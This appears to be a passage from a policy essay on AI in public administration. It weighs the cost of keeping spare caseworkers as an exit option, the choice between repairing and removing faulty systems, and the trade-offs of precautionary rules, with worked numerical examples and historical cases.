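Suppose the agency keeps ten more caseworkers than it needs while the AI system works. They cost 0.6 million a year, or 1.6 million over three years after subtracting the severance the agency would have paid to lay them off.

If the agency then removes the system, it has to recruit 50 people instead of 60. Suppose the ten retained staff also keep the written procedures current and can train recruits in four months instead of six. The exit cost falls from 7.0 million to about 5.5 million. Even if the agency were certain to leave, it would spend 1.6 million to save 1.5 million. At a 30% chance of leaving, the expected saving is only about 0.4 million. If the only benefit is a lower exit cost, retaining the staff is not worth the money, and critics can fairly call them idle capacity.

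The reason to keep the ten caseworkers is to shorten the wait for people who need decisions. If the AI system were suddenly removed, the agency would fall behind by about 3.6 months' worth of claims without them and 2 months' worth with them. If each caseworker decides 100 claims a month, that is 16,000 fewer late claims. With a 30% chance of removal, avoiding each late claim would have to be worth about 240 to justify the cost. That seems plausible for a benefit that pays someone's rent, but not for advertising copy, so a general duty to retain staff would be wasteful.

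The ten can also decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's answers, so that the agency can keep comparing their decisions with the AI's. Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt despite such a comparison, so a regulator would probably have to require the agency to publish the results.

Offices left to themselves will probably keep too few people. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models users who value their own future skill but ignore part of its value to others. Where AI replaces skill, these users adopt more AI than is best for society. This gives the government a reason to require or pay for some spare capacity. A shared reserve would be cheaper. If ten similar agencies shared one team of ten, each would pay 0.06 million a year. But the team could help only one or two agencies at a time, so it would be too small if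 all ten used the same vendor and a regulator recalled its product.

### When removal is the wrong remedy

Even when exit is made easier, repair is worth trying first if its cost, plus the harm done in the meantime, is less than the chance of success multiplied by the cost of removal. Suppose a repair would cost the hypothetical agency 1 million and has a 60% chance of working. If exit costs 7 million, the agency should try the repair as long as the harm during the attempt stays below 3.2 million. Removal would also give up the yearly saving, which strengthens the case for repair.

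This sum doesn't help with harms that money can't compensate for, such as a wrongful arrest. In those cases, the office should suspend the system while engineers work on it. The regulator should also set a deadline for the repair in advance, because the Post Office defended Horizon for years, and people who chose a system may keep believing that the next correction will be the last.

If only some uses cause harm, restricting those uses may be enough. A benefits office could let AI approve claims but leave every refusal to a person. The AI's mistakes would then mostly cost the government money instead of leaving someone without income. If one vendor's product is at fault and a better one exists, switching suppliers is the cheaper remedy.

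That leaves cases in which every available product has the same fault, nobody can verify a repair, or the objection is to any machine making the decision. Even then, the regulator has to ask how people will do the work afterwards, because human officials can treat claimants as harshly as the Dutch benefits officials did.

### What caution costs

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If an AI system would find cancers that doctors miss, some patients will die during a year of testing because their cancers weren't found. Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage inventors. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability might be extended.

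Caution about a new technology can also prolong the use of a worse one. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts projected cancer deaths from the Chernobyl accident at about 4,000, and estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. On those figures, a country that kept burning coal because it feared nuclear accidents may have chosen the greater danger.

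Option value justifies a delay only if someone learns something during it. A rule that slows adoption should therefore name the question to be answered, who must answer it and by when. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who favour speed limits, think in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models was premature. The feared harm did not arrive, so a pause would have achieved less than its supporters hoped, but that doesn't prove the precaution was unwise at the time.

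Precautionary rules can also be hard to reverse. Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations by the end of 2022. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas scarce, the government kept the last three running only until April 2023. The operators had planned their fuel and staff around the closure, so running the stations longer would have required new fuel and more people. A ban on AI in some profession could also be hard to reverse if developers and trained users moved elsewhere.

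So far, most AI rules have been too short-lived for this to matter. The German experience is more relevant to rules that last long enough for companies and staff to organize around them. Review dates would help with such rules, but they also let a useful rule lapse by default, as California's ban on face recognition in police cameras did. One compromise is to let numerical caps expire unless the regulator renews them, but make the duty to keep a tested exit plan permanent. An outdated cap can block useful systems, while keeping an unneeded exit plan costs comparatively little.
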